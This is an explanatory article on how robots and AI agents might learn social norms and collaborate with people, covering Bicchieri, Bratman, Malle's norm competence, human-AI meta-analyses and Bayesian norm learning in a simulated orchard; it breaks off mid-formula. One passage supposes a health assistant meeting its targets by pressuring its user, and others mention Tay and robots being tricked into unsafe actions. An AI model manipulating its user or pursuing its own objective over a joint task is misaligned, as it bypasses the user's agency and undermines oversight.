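# Human-machine collaboration through learned social norms

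## What are social norms, and what is a learning agent?

Human-machine collaboration through learned social norms is a goal of research in artificial intelligence and robotics. Researchers want robots and software agents to work with people as partners and to pick up a group's unwritten rules from experience, as a new colleague does, so that nobody has to program every rule in advance. The goal combines the study of social norms, which philosophers, economists and psychologists share, with machine learning, in which a program improves through data or practice. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated worlds and short laboratory tasks.

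In this literature, an agent is a software or robotic system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. Most of the remaining vocabulary can be illustrated by two people walking towards each other in a corridor so narrow that somebody has to move over. In one building, everyone keeps to the right. In a hospital, people may also stand aside for anyone pushing a bed.

### Norms, conventions and sanctions

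A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow, expect each other to follow, and usually back with approval or disapproval. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a stricter definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and would prefer to follow it if they have two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it. Some people will comply only if they also believe that the others may reward or punish them.

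In the hospital corridor, "people here stand aside for beds" is an empirical expectation, and "people here think I ought to stand aside for beds" is a normative one. A person can have the first kind without the second. A visitor may notice that everyone walks on the right without knowing whether anyone would mind if she didn't. People also misjudge one another. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Such mistakes can sustain a norm, with each person complying because the others seem to care.

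A norm also doesn't have to show up as a visible habit. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. The norm of returning favours shaped what they did, although an observer would have seen hardly any favours.

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, followed because others follow it. Keeping right in the corridor is a convention, since keeping left would work as well. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis analyzed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). It is arbitrary because some other regularity could have served, and self-perpetuating because nobody has reason to depart from it while the others follow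 it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view, and argues that a single person can have conventions too, between past and future selves.

Some AI researchers now define a convention without reference to what anyone gains. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) define it as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Their test is whether the behaviour would change if the precedents in someone's memory were replaced with different ones. They object to payoff-based accounts because the modeller has to choose the payoffs, and a small change in their order can overturn the result. That objection is fair, and it applies to the tables below, whose numbers are illustrative.

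A sanction is an act that shows approval or disapproval of someone's behaviour and rewards or punishes them. Examples are a nod of thanks to the person who stood aside and a scowl at the person who didn't. Leibo and colleagues stress that a sanction also shows onlookers what the group considers proper. Sanctions only partly explain why people comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that people often follow a norm even in complete anonymity, with almost no risk of being discovered.

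Conventions and norms are hard to separate in practice. Lewis expected conventions to turn into norms, because people tend to reproach or distrust anyone they see departing from a convention. Driving on the wrong side of the road, for example, is a failure to coordinate that other drivers also regard as reckless. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency to reproach people does not make "ought" part of what a convention is.

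### Two jobs a norm can do

Suppose Ana and Ben meet in the corridor, and each can keep to their own right or left. The first number in each cell is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben keeps right | Ben keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana and Ben pass smoothly if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they block each other. Game theorists call each of the two good outcomes a Nash equilibrium, because neither person can do better by changing course alone. Nothing in the table favours one over the other, so Ana can reason perfectly and still bump into Ben. A convention settles which side they both use. Here an empirical expectation is enough, because once Ana expects Ben to keep right, it is in her own interest to keep right too.

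Giving way is a little harder when only one person can get through at a time. Each would rather go first but prefers waiting to a standoff. Going first might be worth 2 and waiting 1, with 0 for each if both push ahead. A rule such as "the bed goes first" still solves the problem, but it gives the same side the better outcome every time.

In their review of work in cognitive science, *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions* (2018), Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone observe that drivers keep strictly to one side of the road, while pedestrians often work out how to pass each other as they go. They suggest that strong norms emerge only when working it out each time is too slow or too burdensome. In a laboratory game that Hawkins and Goldstone published in 2016, pairs of people steered towards two prizes, and neither player got a bonus if both went for the same one. Players who could see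 each other and change direction mid-course mostly relied on such adjustments when the prizes were 1 and 2 cents, but developed stable arrangements, such as taking turns at the larger prize, when the prizes were 1 and 4 cents.

The other purpose of social norms is to stop free-riding. Suppose boxes have piled up in the corridor outside Ana's and Ben's doors, and each can clear their own pile or leave it. The payoffs are the ones Bicchieri uses for the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this kind of conflict.

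| | Ben clears | Ben leaves boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana clears** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana leaves boxes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana gets 1 more by leaving her boxes: 4 instead of 3 if he clears his, and 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't. The same holds for Ben. So both leave their boxes and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by clearing them. This is a two-person version of the free-rider problem, in which everyone gains if enough people contribute, but each person gains more by leaving the work to others. An empirical expectation no longer helps, because Ana still does better by leaving her boxes when she expects Ben to clear his.

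Sanctions can change which choice is better for Ana. If leaving boxes brings a reproach that lowers the offender's payoff by 2, she gets 2 or −1 for leaving them and 3 or 0 for clearing, so clearing is better in both cases. Any sanction greater than 1 would have the same effect. But somebody has to deliver the reproach and usually loses something by doing so, so each neighbour would prefer that another did it. The same arithmetic would also work for a bad rule. In a mathematical model from 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that punishment can sustain any behaviour, even a harmful one.

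In Bicchieri's own solution, the norm changes people's preferences. If Ana expects Ben to clear his boxes and believes that he thinks she ought to clear hers, then clearing together becomes her best outcome, and leaving her boxes while he clears drops from best to third best. The dilemma becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, both clearing or both leaving. Which one they reach depends on how confident each is that the other will clear. Suppose Ana's four outcomes have the values 3 (both clear), 2 (both leave), 1 (only Ben clears) and 0 (only Ana clears), and let *p* be the probability she puts on Ben clearing. Clearing is worth 3*p* to her and leaving is worth 2 − *p*, so she clears only if *p* is above one half. Other values with the same ranking would move the threshold but not remove it, and below it even people who would gladly follow the norm stop following it.

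### How people learn norms

A newcomer can start learning a group's norms by watching. Hawkins and colleagues write that people who assume some norm governs others' behaviour, but do not know which, can try to infer it from what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reports that preschoolers pick up norms without explicit teaching and sometimes conclude that a rule exists after seeing an action just once.

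People also infer norms too quickly. In experiments from 2018 and 2019, both children and adults, in the United States and China, disapproved of group members who departed from a behaviour that was merely common in the group. They treated what most people do as what people ought to do, a distinction captured by Bicchieri's two expectations. Prohibitions, by contrast, are hard to infer from behaviour. A person new to a country does not see anyone doing what the local norms forbid, and cannot easily tell a forbidden act from one that nobody happens to feel like doing.

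Instruction can clarify norms that are hard to learn from observation alone. In *Moral Learning*, Nichols (2026) counts learning from testimony, or what other people say, as a critical part of how people acquire moral norms and values. Nichols also distinguishes between thinking "people shouldn't do this" and thinking "I am required to stop people from doing this". Someone who walks down the corridor a hundred times without incident is unlikely to learn which of the two applies to blocking a bed, but a nurse could explain it in one sentence.

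People learn many other norms by being corrected. Many small prohibitions, such as the one against staring at passers-by, are not written into law, and Bicchieri thinks people can learn them only by trial and error. But people who break a norm may never find out what they did wrong. When researchers asked people to record how they responded to norm violations in daily life, few reported confronting the offender. They gossiped or kept their distance instead.

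Nichols points out that learning requires both input and a psychology that can use it. Human infants start with a good deal of that psychology. For example, newborns cry more at a recording of another newborn's crying than at equally loud white noise. A machine starts with whatever its designers and training data have given it.

### Agents that learn

In *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) ran the corridor as an online experiment with 25 pairs of people. Each pair played on a grid five squares long and three wide, and each player started on the other's goal. On every turn, both players simultaneously moved one square or waited. If they tried to enter the same square or swap places, they collided and stayed where they were. Both earned a ten-cent bonus if they reached their goals at the same time, and to do that at least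 one of them had to leave the middle row.

The game is a Markov game (also called a stochastic game), the mathematical model that AI researchers use for most problems of this kind. In a Markov game, several agents act over time, each with its own reward, and their joint actions change a shared state. In the corridor, the state is both players' positions, the joint action is their pair of moves, and a rule gives the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens, here a positive number for arriving together. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed, such as "if someone is coming, step to the right".

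In reinforcement learning, an agent changes its policy to obtain more reward. Its first moves may be close to random. When a round ends well, the training procedure makes the moves that led there more likely next time, and after many rounds the agent has a usable policy. Designers usually give later rewards less weight. Ho and colleagues used a factor of 0.95 per step in their models, so a reward ten steps further off counts for about 60 per cent as much. They also note that a Markov game with several rewards has no direct counterpart to a lone agent's single best policy, because what is best for one player depends on what the others do.

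In imitation learning, an agent trains on recordings of how people or other agents behaved, without any reward for outcomes, and its policy comes to reproduce that behavior. An agent that copied the people in a keep-right building would keep right, though it might do something odd in situations the recordings left out. Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself or with partners trained alongside it. It can produce vast amounts of practice without any people, but the agent may learn a convention that people don't follow. In the first payoff table, two copies may settle on keeping left and score 1 every time, but either of them would score 0 in the keep-right building.

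The human players in the 2016 study soon found an arrangement and mostly kept it. Among the 23 pairs that won more than half of their 20 rounds, players changed how they passed in 14 per cent of rounds, far less often than simulated agents that each only responded to a prediction of the other's next move.

### Three kinds of shared experience

Shared experience means events that several parties took part in or observed, and that each can learn from. Machines that learn norms use three kinds: observed behaviour, public sanctions and joint work.

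Observed behaviour, such as people walking past, is mostly evidence about the empirical expectation. An agent that has seen a hundred people keep right has good grounds for predicting that the next person will too, but weak grounds for predicting whether anyone would object if the agent kept left.

Public sanctions are the thanks and scowls that bystanders can see. They provide evidence about the normative expectation, and a single scowl may provide more than a hundred smooth passes. But sanctions are scarcer than smooth passes because people seldom confront each other, and an onlooker may misread them, for example if a scowl was about the noise of the trolley.

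People who work together build up a history with particular partners. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes what is appropriate among strangers, where norms govern, from what is appropriate because of a personal relationship's history. For example, Ana and Ben may have a habit that Ana steps into the doorway when Ben has the trolley, and nobody else in the building needs to know about it.

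Hawkins and colleagues review laboratory drawing games that show how such habits form. One player sketches a word and the other guesses it. Over repeated rounds, the sketches shrink to a few strokes that outsiders cannot read, but only if the guesser can give feedback. In similar games, a player who gets a new partner goes back to the long version. But when each member of a small group played with all the others in turn, the players became increasingly willing to start with whatever had worked last time, until the whole group shared one convention.

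## What would it mean for people and machines to collaborate through learned norms?

Ana and Ben can pass each other in the corridor without doing anything together. The philosopher Michael Bratman makes this point in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) with an example from Margaret Gilbert. People walking alongside each other on a crowded pavement keep adjusting to avoid colliding, yet they are not taking a walk together. Similarly, a robot that has learned to keep right can avoid people without acting together with them. Researchers who talk about collaboration want more than this from a robot, and many start from Bratman's work to explain what else is needed.

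### Three conditions for acting together

In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1999, first published in 1992), Bratman points out that two people can paint the same house without cooperating, for example if neither knows about the other, or neither cares. To cooperate, they also need mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support.

In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (2022), the design researcher Nazli Cila applies these conditions to machines and explains them with two flatmates, John and Bob, cleaning their living room. They are mutually responsive if each adjusts to what the other is doing and plans to do, so that John finishes dusting before Bob starts vacuuming. Bratman requires more than an agreement that John will vacuum before work and Bob will mop in the evening, which he calls "prepackaged cooperation". Commitment to the joint activity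 means that each intends that they clean the room together, and will make a new plan if the first one fails. They can have different reasons, such as John wanting a clean room and Bob hoping to find a lost earphone. Commitment to mutual support means that Bob is prepared to lift the sofa so that John can vacuum under it. He may decline if helping would be too great a burden, but he has to consider it.

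Their plans also have to fit together. If John will only use ecological cleaning products and Bob secretly pours something stronger into the bucket, the room gets clean but they have not cooperated.

In the 2022 version, Bratman uses a trip to Boston to spell out the intentions involved. Each traveller intends that they go together, and that this come about partly because the other intends it too, which rules out forcing the other into the boot of the car. Each also intends that their plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Other things equal, each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

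Bratman deliberately leaves obligations off the list, because people can act together without a norm that obliges them to. The members of a string quartet could all admire Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, and insist that they owe each other nothing, yet still play well together. But norms make it much easier for people to fit their plans together. John and Bob don't have to discuss whether to dust or vacuum first if everyone they know dusts first.

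The goal, then, is for a person and a machine to work on something together, each adjusting to the other and helping when needed. Norms that the machine has learned, at least partly from shared experience, settle much of what the two would otherwise have to negotiate or a designer would have to foresee. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, gives norms a similar role. It sorts the capabilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and treats norms as institutions that work without a central authority.

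### Which conditions could a machine meet?

Mutual responsiveness is the easiest condition to check by observing behavior. Cila describes Joggobot, a drone that flies ahead of a runner and has to work out whether the runner wants to speed up, slow down or turn. Machines can also give and request help. In a 2016 experiment on handling objects, people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, and preferred it to one that waited for a request or for signs of trouble. Another robot, CoBot, asked office workers to move chairs or tell it where it was, and some of them interrupted meetings to help.

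But help that suits one group can be unwelcome in another. Cila reviews a study of voice assistants in which participants expected a home assistant to report an emergency. One parent thought a teenager drinking beer would be an emergency, which other households might dispute. An assistant therefore has to account for the household's norms as well as detect the beer.

Commitment is much harder to judge from behaviour. A machine that is committed to a joint activity looks the same as one whose own objective happens to coincide with it. The difference shows only when that objective conflicts with the activity, for example when a health assistant could meet its targets by pressuring its user. Cila argues that such steering bypasses the user's agency, and that users should be able to see an assistant's intentions and rules before agreeing to work with it.

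Does the machine need to have real intentions? Cila thinks people cannot help seeing machines as acting on beliefs and desires, and that this impression is illusory but can be useful. Bratman offers sufficient conditions for acting together, and allows that different psychological mechanisms could also make it possible. His account therefore doesn't exclude machines, but anyone who wants to include them has to show what in the machine keeps it on the joint task when something else would score better. To clean a room with a machine, John may need only that it reliably stays on the task in such cases. That reliability would not make the machine answerable for a broken vase, and Cila keeps the duty of oversight with people.

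A machine cannot meet the openness requirement alone, because the person also has to understand the machine. According to CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency, a paper led by the roboticist Dana Kulić argues that human-robot teams need an up-to-date shared understanding of each member's abilities, limits and role. As an example of what happens without this understanding, Cila describes Nest thermostat owners who overestimated how much the device could learn about their habits and wasted energy as a result.

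### Robots that learn with people

Dey, Riener and Dosen stated the goal most directly in a 2026 Viewpoint in the journal *Science Robotics*. They want robot foundation models to "learn with humans and other robots, not merely for them". These models are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

In the position paper *Redefining Robot Generalization Through Interactive Intelligence* (2025), Sharmita Dey criticizes developers for usually training a robot as if it acted alone. If someone told a robot halfway through a task to hand over a block instead of putting it down, Dey writes, Gato, a general-purpose model from 2022, could not follow the new instruction without an external reset or retraining. Neither Gato nor RT-1, another model from that year, kept a lasting record of a particular user's preferences. Both models also failed to account for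 the way people adapt. For example, someone with a powered artificial leg changes how they walk in response to the leg while the leg adjusts to them.

The Viewpoint names six design pillars: interaction priors, partner modelling, modular and composable policies, norm adaptation, trust-aware memory, and communication. A care robot can illustrate them. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), an interview with Dey, describes a hypothetical, more adaptive version of Paro, a robotic seal for people with dementia. This version would learn that Sally, who is 96, gets anxious in the evenings, responds better to jokes than to reassurance, and resists reminders unless they come after a favourite song.

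Interaction priors are the robot's assumptions about dealing with people before it has met Sally, such as that people take turns when they talk. Dey says that humans bring social common sense to a new partner and that robots lack it. Partner modelling then gives the robot an estimate of what Sally in particular wants, knows and is likely to do. If she refuses her pill on three quiet evenings and takes it on two evenings after a song, the robot should become more confident that a song helps, but cautiously, since her daughter may have phoned on those two evenings. Some evidence from simulation suggests that such models can arise without anyone designing them. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* trained simple agents with varied partners in a simulated kitchen, and found that the agents had come to represent how good each partner was at the tasks.

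Modular policies make playing a song, telling a joke, giving a reminder and calling a nurse separate skills, so the robot can reorder them to change Sally's routine without learning everything again. Trust-aware memory keeps a record of successes, failures and preferences, because Dey thinks trust grows out of a history of interactions. Communication lets a nurse tell the robot why Sally refused, and lets the robot report that Sally hasn't mentioned her daughter for two weeks.

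Adapting to norms differs from learning Sally's preferences. The song before the pill is a habit between Sally and the robot, whereas a rule that nobody discusses medication in front of visitors would apply to every resident of the care home. Norms and preferences can conflict. A robot that learned only from Sally's reactions might find that she is happiest when it never mentions the pill. The home's norm that residents get their medication has to limit what the robot learns from her.

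The Viewpoint is a proposal, so it cannot show that a robot with all six features would work. In the interview, Dey says the hardest problems are learning norms across cultures and contexts, coping with human behaviour the robot has never seen, and balancing adaptation against safety. Data are also scarce, because researchers cannot collect physical interactions from the internet as they can text. More data may come from a five-year project that UT Austin (2026) announced in August, in which six universities and industry partners will place assistive robots in everyday settings.

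### What a robot has to know about a norm

To make "norm adaptation" concrete, we have to specify what the robot would store and change. Malle, Bello and Scheutz give the most detailed answer in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019). They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough people follow it and enough demand that others do. These two conditions are close to Bicchieri's. An agent represents the norm only if it knows that both conditions are true, and it complies only if it tries to follow the instruction for that reason.

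Collaborating through learned norms requires more than good behaviour. An agent that has copied people in a corridor may keep right perfectly, but it cannot tell whether keeping right is a norm, a habit or just the easiest way to walk. It also cannot recognise that two norms conflict, because it has no norms to compare.

Malle and colleagues suggest writing a norm as *D*(*A*, *C*), where *A* is an action, *C* is a context, and *D* is a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the action is forbidden, 0.5 means it is optional, and 1 means it is required. Values in between stand for weaker demands, such as "frowned upon" or "suggested". The agent also needs an estimate of how many people comply. One version of the proposal expresses this estimate as a range of uncertainty around *D*.

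Which norms apply depends heavily on context. In early research, Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95 per cent of the prescriptions people named applied to just one scene. So a robot has to recognise where it is, what is going on and who has which role, and then activate the right norms. Malle and colleagues considered this kind of scene understanding out of reach in 2019, but that judgement is now out of date. Dey's 2025 paper describes models that combine language and images as a flexible interface for perception and reasoning. Even if a robot can correctly describe a room with a bed and three visitors, though, it still has to work out which rules apply there.

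Once norms are active, they have to affect what the robot does. Prescriptions give it goals, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal by forbidden means. Checking every possible action against every norm would take too much computing, so Malle and colleagues suggest comparing a planned goal with the short list of things the context prescribes. If the goal isn't on the list, the robot can ask.

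For conflicts, they point to a 2018 algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that minimises the total penalty for violations, with higher penalties for stronger norms and longer violations. Suppose Sally's pill is due at eight, and her song has three minutes left. The robot scores giving the pill on time at 0.9 and interrupting a song at 0.2, and treats the distance from 0.5 as the penalty per minute. The penalty is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for waiting and 0.3 for a one-minute interruption, so the robot interrupts. A nurse who knew that "at eight" meant "around eight" would let the song finish. The numbers are made up, but they illustrate a real difficulty, which is that the algorithm cannot correct a norm that the robot has stored too crudely.

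Finally, the agent has to learn new norms and update old ones. Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence it can use: instruction, observation, other people's approval or disapproval, and how an action burdens the person who does it and benefits others. Each kind has gaps, so they want designers to supply starting values, which the robot then revises by watching people and asking them.

### Partners, tools and fixed rules

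A vacuum cleaner can do its job without any model of why John is cleaning. People can predict a good tool, switch it off and hold somebody responsible for it, all of which is harder with a machine that keeps learning. *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment (2026)* describes how current methods to teach a robot require a person to supervise it constantly and understand exactly where its behaviour is wrong, which can be demanding and confusing even if the robot ends up with a perfect model of what the person wanted. A social robot also sometimes does no more than a cheaper sign could. Cila makes this point about robots that recited distancing rules in supermarkets during the Covid-19 pandemic, and notes that a thermal camera could have replaced the ones that took people's temperature.

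The tool view is weaker where the person's needs change from moment to moment, because the person has to do all the adapting. That is fine with a vacuum cleaner but much less so with an artificial leg. Many artificial legs switch between standing, walking and climbing when a sensor reading crosses a fixed threshold. Dey grants that such controllers are simple and easy to interpret, but they can lag when the wearer suddenly changes pace, and they store little about the wearer.

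Another group of critics accepts machines as partners but doesn't want them to imitate people. Welge and Hassenzahl, whose work Cila reviews, list social "superpowers" that robots have because they are things, such as endless patience and never taking anything personally. Other researchers compare robots to working animals, which people value for abilities that humans lack. Dey, by contrast, says in the interview that people will interact better with robots that look more like them. Two experiments in Cila's review give reason to doubt this. In one, the acceleration and curvature of a robot's movements did more to convey emotion than facial features. In the other, people were less satisfied when a robot explained its behaviour by a humanlike need, such as social contact, than when it referred to its intentions and actions.

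This objection also applies to norms. Malle and colleagues describe a learner that watches a classroom, fails to distinguish the roles, and concludes that the teacher is breaking the rules that the pupils follow. A robot that watches nurses could make a similar mistake about itself, because it would learn what people expect of nurses when they may expect something else of a robot.

The third dispute is over who should write the norms. Designers can inspect and test a rule before anyone gets hurt, whereas a machine that learns by trial and error makes mistakes around real people. Some people will also teach a machine badly on purpose, as users did with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, in *Beyond alignment* (2026), argue that robots need layered safety guardrails because people can trick them into unsafe actions. But if nearly every norm is specific to its context,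 no designer can write them all down. Malle and colleagues therefore call a hybrid the safest and most effective approach, with legal, moral and social norms built in from the start, plus the ability to learn. Dey's position is similar, since she wants people to supervise what a robot learns and to begin with controlled experiences. The remaining dispute is over which norms experience may change. Sally's song is an easy case, but the robot's learning should not determine whether she gets her pill at all.

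### Do people and AI do better together?

This discussion assumes that working together is worth the effort. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested that assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covered 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 28 October 2024.

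On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). The first figure may be somewhat inflated, because tests suggested that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people. The tests found no such bias in the second figure.

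The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI outperformed people, adding them made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
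|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options, and gained 0.19 when they created something such as a text or an image. With only 34 such results, the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

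These experiments are weak evidence about partners in Bratman's sense. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is closer to consulting a reference book than to cleaning a room with Bob. Only three experiments divided the work in advance between the person and the AI. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone, such as walking with a powered leg. It does show that two capable parties can do worse together than one of them would alone, so a designer cannot assume that collaboration will help.

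The 2024 analysis covered mostly older, non-generative systems, but newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. The same research group's *AutoAnalysis (2026)*, an automated update from October 2026, pools 1,955 effects and finds that human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 cases where researchers had also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

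Part of the problem may be that participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy (2025)* re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most had neglected features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. When people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI combination tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Other differences between the studies could explain this pattern, but it fits the idea that partners need experience with each other to learn what the other is good at.

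*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (November 2026) also treats collaboration as a skill. People working alone answered 55.5 per cent of its questions correctly, and people working with the language model GPT-4o did better than the model alone. The skill was in getting useful information from the model, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model leaves a person fewer errors to catch.

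## How can a machine work out a group's norms by watching?

A robot that starts work in a care home will see hundreds of people pass in the corridors before anyone has time to explain a rule to it. But inferring norms from what people do is difficult because behaviour has many causes. If nobody takes the biscuits on the nurses' desk, there may be a norm against it, or the biscuits may be stale. To tell which, the robot needs some idea of what people would do if there were no norm.

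Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, describe simulated agents that learn norms by watching others. Each agent knows what the others want, predicts how they would act if they pursued only that, and treats departures from this prediction as evidence of norms. It starts with a probability that each possible norm exists and uses Bayesian inference to revise that probability with every action it sees.

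### Norms in a simulated orchard

The agents move around a grid with apple orchards and a river, simulated in Melting Pot, which is software from the AI company DeepMind. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so an agent that strips an orchard leaves little for later. The river gets dirtier over time, which slows regrowth, and an agent gets no direct reward for cleaning it. That makes cleaning a free-rider problem, like the boxes in Ana and Ben's corridor. Each agent has a marked territory, though the marking has no physical effect. Each agent also looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

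Oldenburg and Tan call this a norm-augmented Markov game. They write a norm as a function *ν* that takes an agent's history of states and actions, *h*, and gives 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has complied. There are two kinds:

- A prohibition names an action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a square if the square holds apples and lies in someone else's territory.
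- An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, an agent that looks like a cleaner must have cleaned it within 20 steps.

These norms either hold or don't, unlike Malle and colleagues' graded norms. The numbers between 0 and 1 measure the learner's uncertainty about whether a norm holds.

The learner's central assumption is that everyone shares the same norms. For each candidate norm, it starts with a probability that all agents comply at least 1 − *ε* of the time, where *ε* is a tolerated rate of violations. It treats the other agents as if they knew the norms with certainty. This is often false, since some may be learning too, but it means the learner doesn't have to work out what everyone believes about everyone else. It also lets the learner pool evidence from different agents, so a farmer and a cleaner who both leave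 a neighbour's apples alone provide evidence for the same norm.

The learner acquires what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The model does not represent whether the others think one *ought* to leave the apples alone, or whether they would mind if someone took them.

### From behaviour to belief

After each observed action *a* in state *s*, the learner updates its belief in every candidate norm separately:

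*P*ₜ₊₁(*ν*) ∝ π(*a* | *h*, *s*, *ν*) × *P*ₜ(*ν*)

To update its belief that the norm exists, the learner multiplies its old belief by the probability that someone following the norm would have acted this way. It does the same calculation for the case without the norm, then scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the norm in question forbids picking a neighbour's apples, and the learner gives it a prior probability of 0.05, the value in Oldenburg and Tan's experiments. Suppose also that an agent walking by would leave the apples with probability 0.95 if the norm exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. These two numbers are illustrative. After one agent has left the apples, the belief is

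(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.0475 / 0.3325 ≈ 0.14.

Further observations of the same kind raise it quickly:

| Agents seen leaving the apples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief in the norm** | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

If a sixth agent then picks the apples, belief falls to 0.54. One violation outweighs two observations of compliance, because someone who follows the norm picks the apples only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for someone who doesn't.

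The learner gets these probabilities by planning as if it were the other agent. It calculates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the other agent can expect after action *a* in state *s*, and assumes that the agent chooses *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*). Better actions are more likely, but the agent may still choose a worse one. A norm lowers the value of actions that violate it, which makes them less likely. In the experiments, an apple was worth 1 and breaking a prohibition carried a penalty of 1. If an agent could only take one apple or walk past and get nothing, it would walk past with probability 1 / (1 + *e*) ≈ 0.27 without the norm and 0.5 with it. Seeing the agent walk past would be weaker evidence for the norm than in the example above, and the learner would need ten observations instead of six for its belief to pass 0.95.

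This step makes it easier to infer prohibitions from behaviour. An agent that walks past an apple is giving something up, but the learner can tell this only because it knows the agents want apples. If they had just eaten and would have left the apples 90 per cent of the time anyway, five observations should raise the learner's belief in a prohibition from 0.05 to about 0.06. A learner that still assumed 30 per cent would reach 0.94. In the orchard, every agent likes apples equally and the learner can see everything. A robot in a care home would have to estimate both the residents' wishes and the home's norms from the same behaviour.

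### From belief to action

Learning that a norm exists does not yet give an agent a reason to follow it. Oldenburg and Tan supply the reason by subtracting an expected cost of violation from the agent's reward. When beliefs about the norms are independent of each other, their formula comes to

*R*′ = *R* − Σ *P*(*ν*) *C*(*ν*) *ν*(*h*),

where *R* is the ordinary reward, *C*(*ν*) is how much the agent dislikes breaking norm *ν*, and the sum runs over all candidate norms. If a violation costs as much as two apples and belief in the norm is 0.63, picking a neighbour's apple is worth 1 − 0.63 × 2 = −0.26, and the agent leaves it. At a belief of 0.35 the apple is worth 0.30, and the agent takes it.

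In general, the agent would have to average over every possible combination of norms. With 68 candidates there are about 300 billion billion combinations, so Oldenburg and Tan use two shortcuts. With thresholding, the agent follows a norm once its belief in that norm reaches 0.95 and otherwise ignores it. In the example, it would still pick apples after five observations, when its belief is 0.94, and would stop after the sixth. With sampling, the agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again. At a belief of 0.63, it would respect the neighbour's apples about 63 per cent of the time. Sampling makes behaviour less steady, but it lets an agent try out norms it isn't sure about.

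The agent plans by simulating up to 20 steps ahead. The value of an action is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)].

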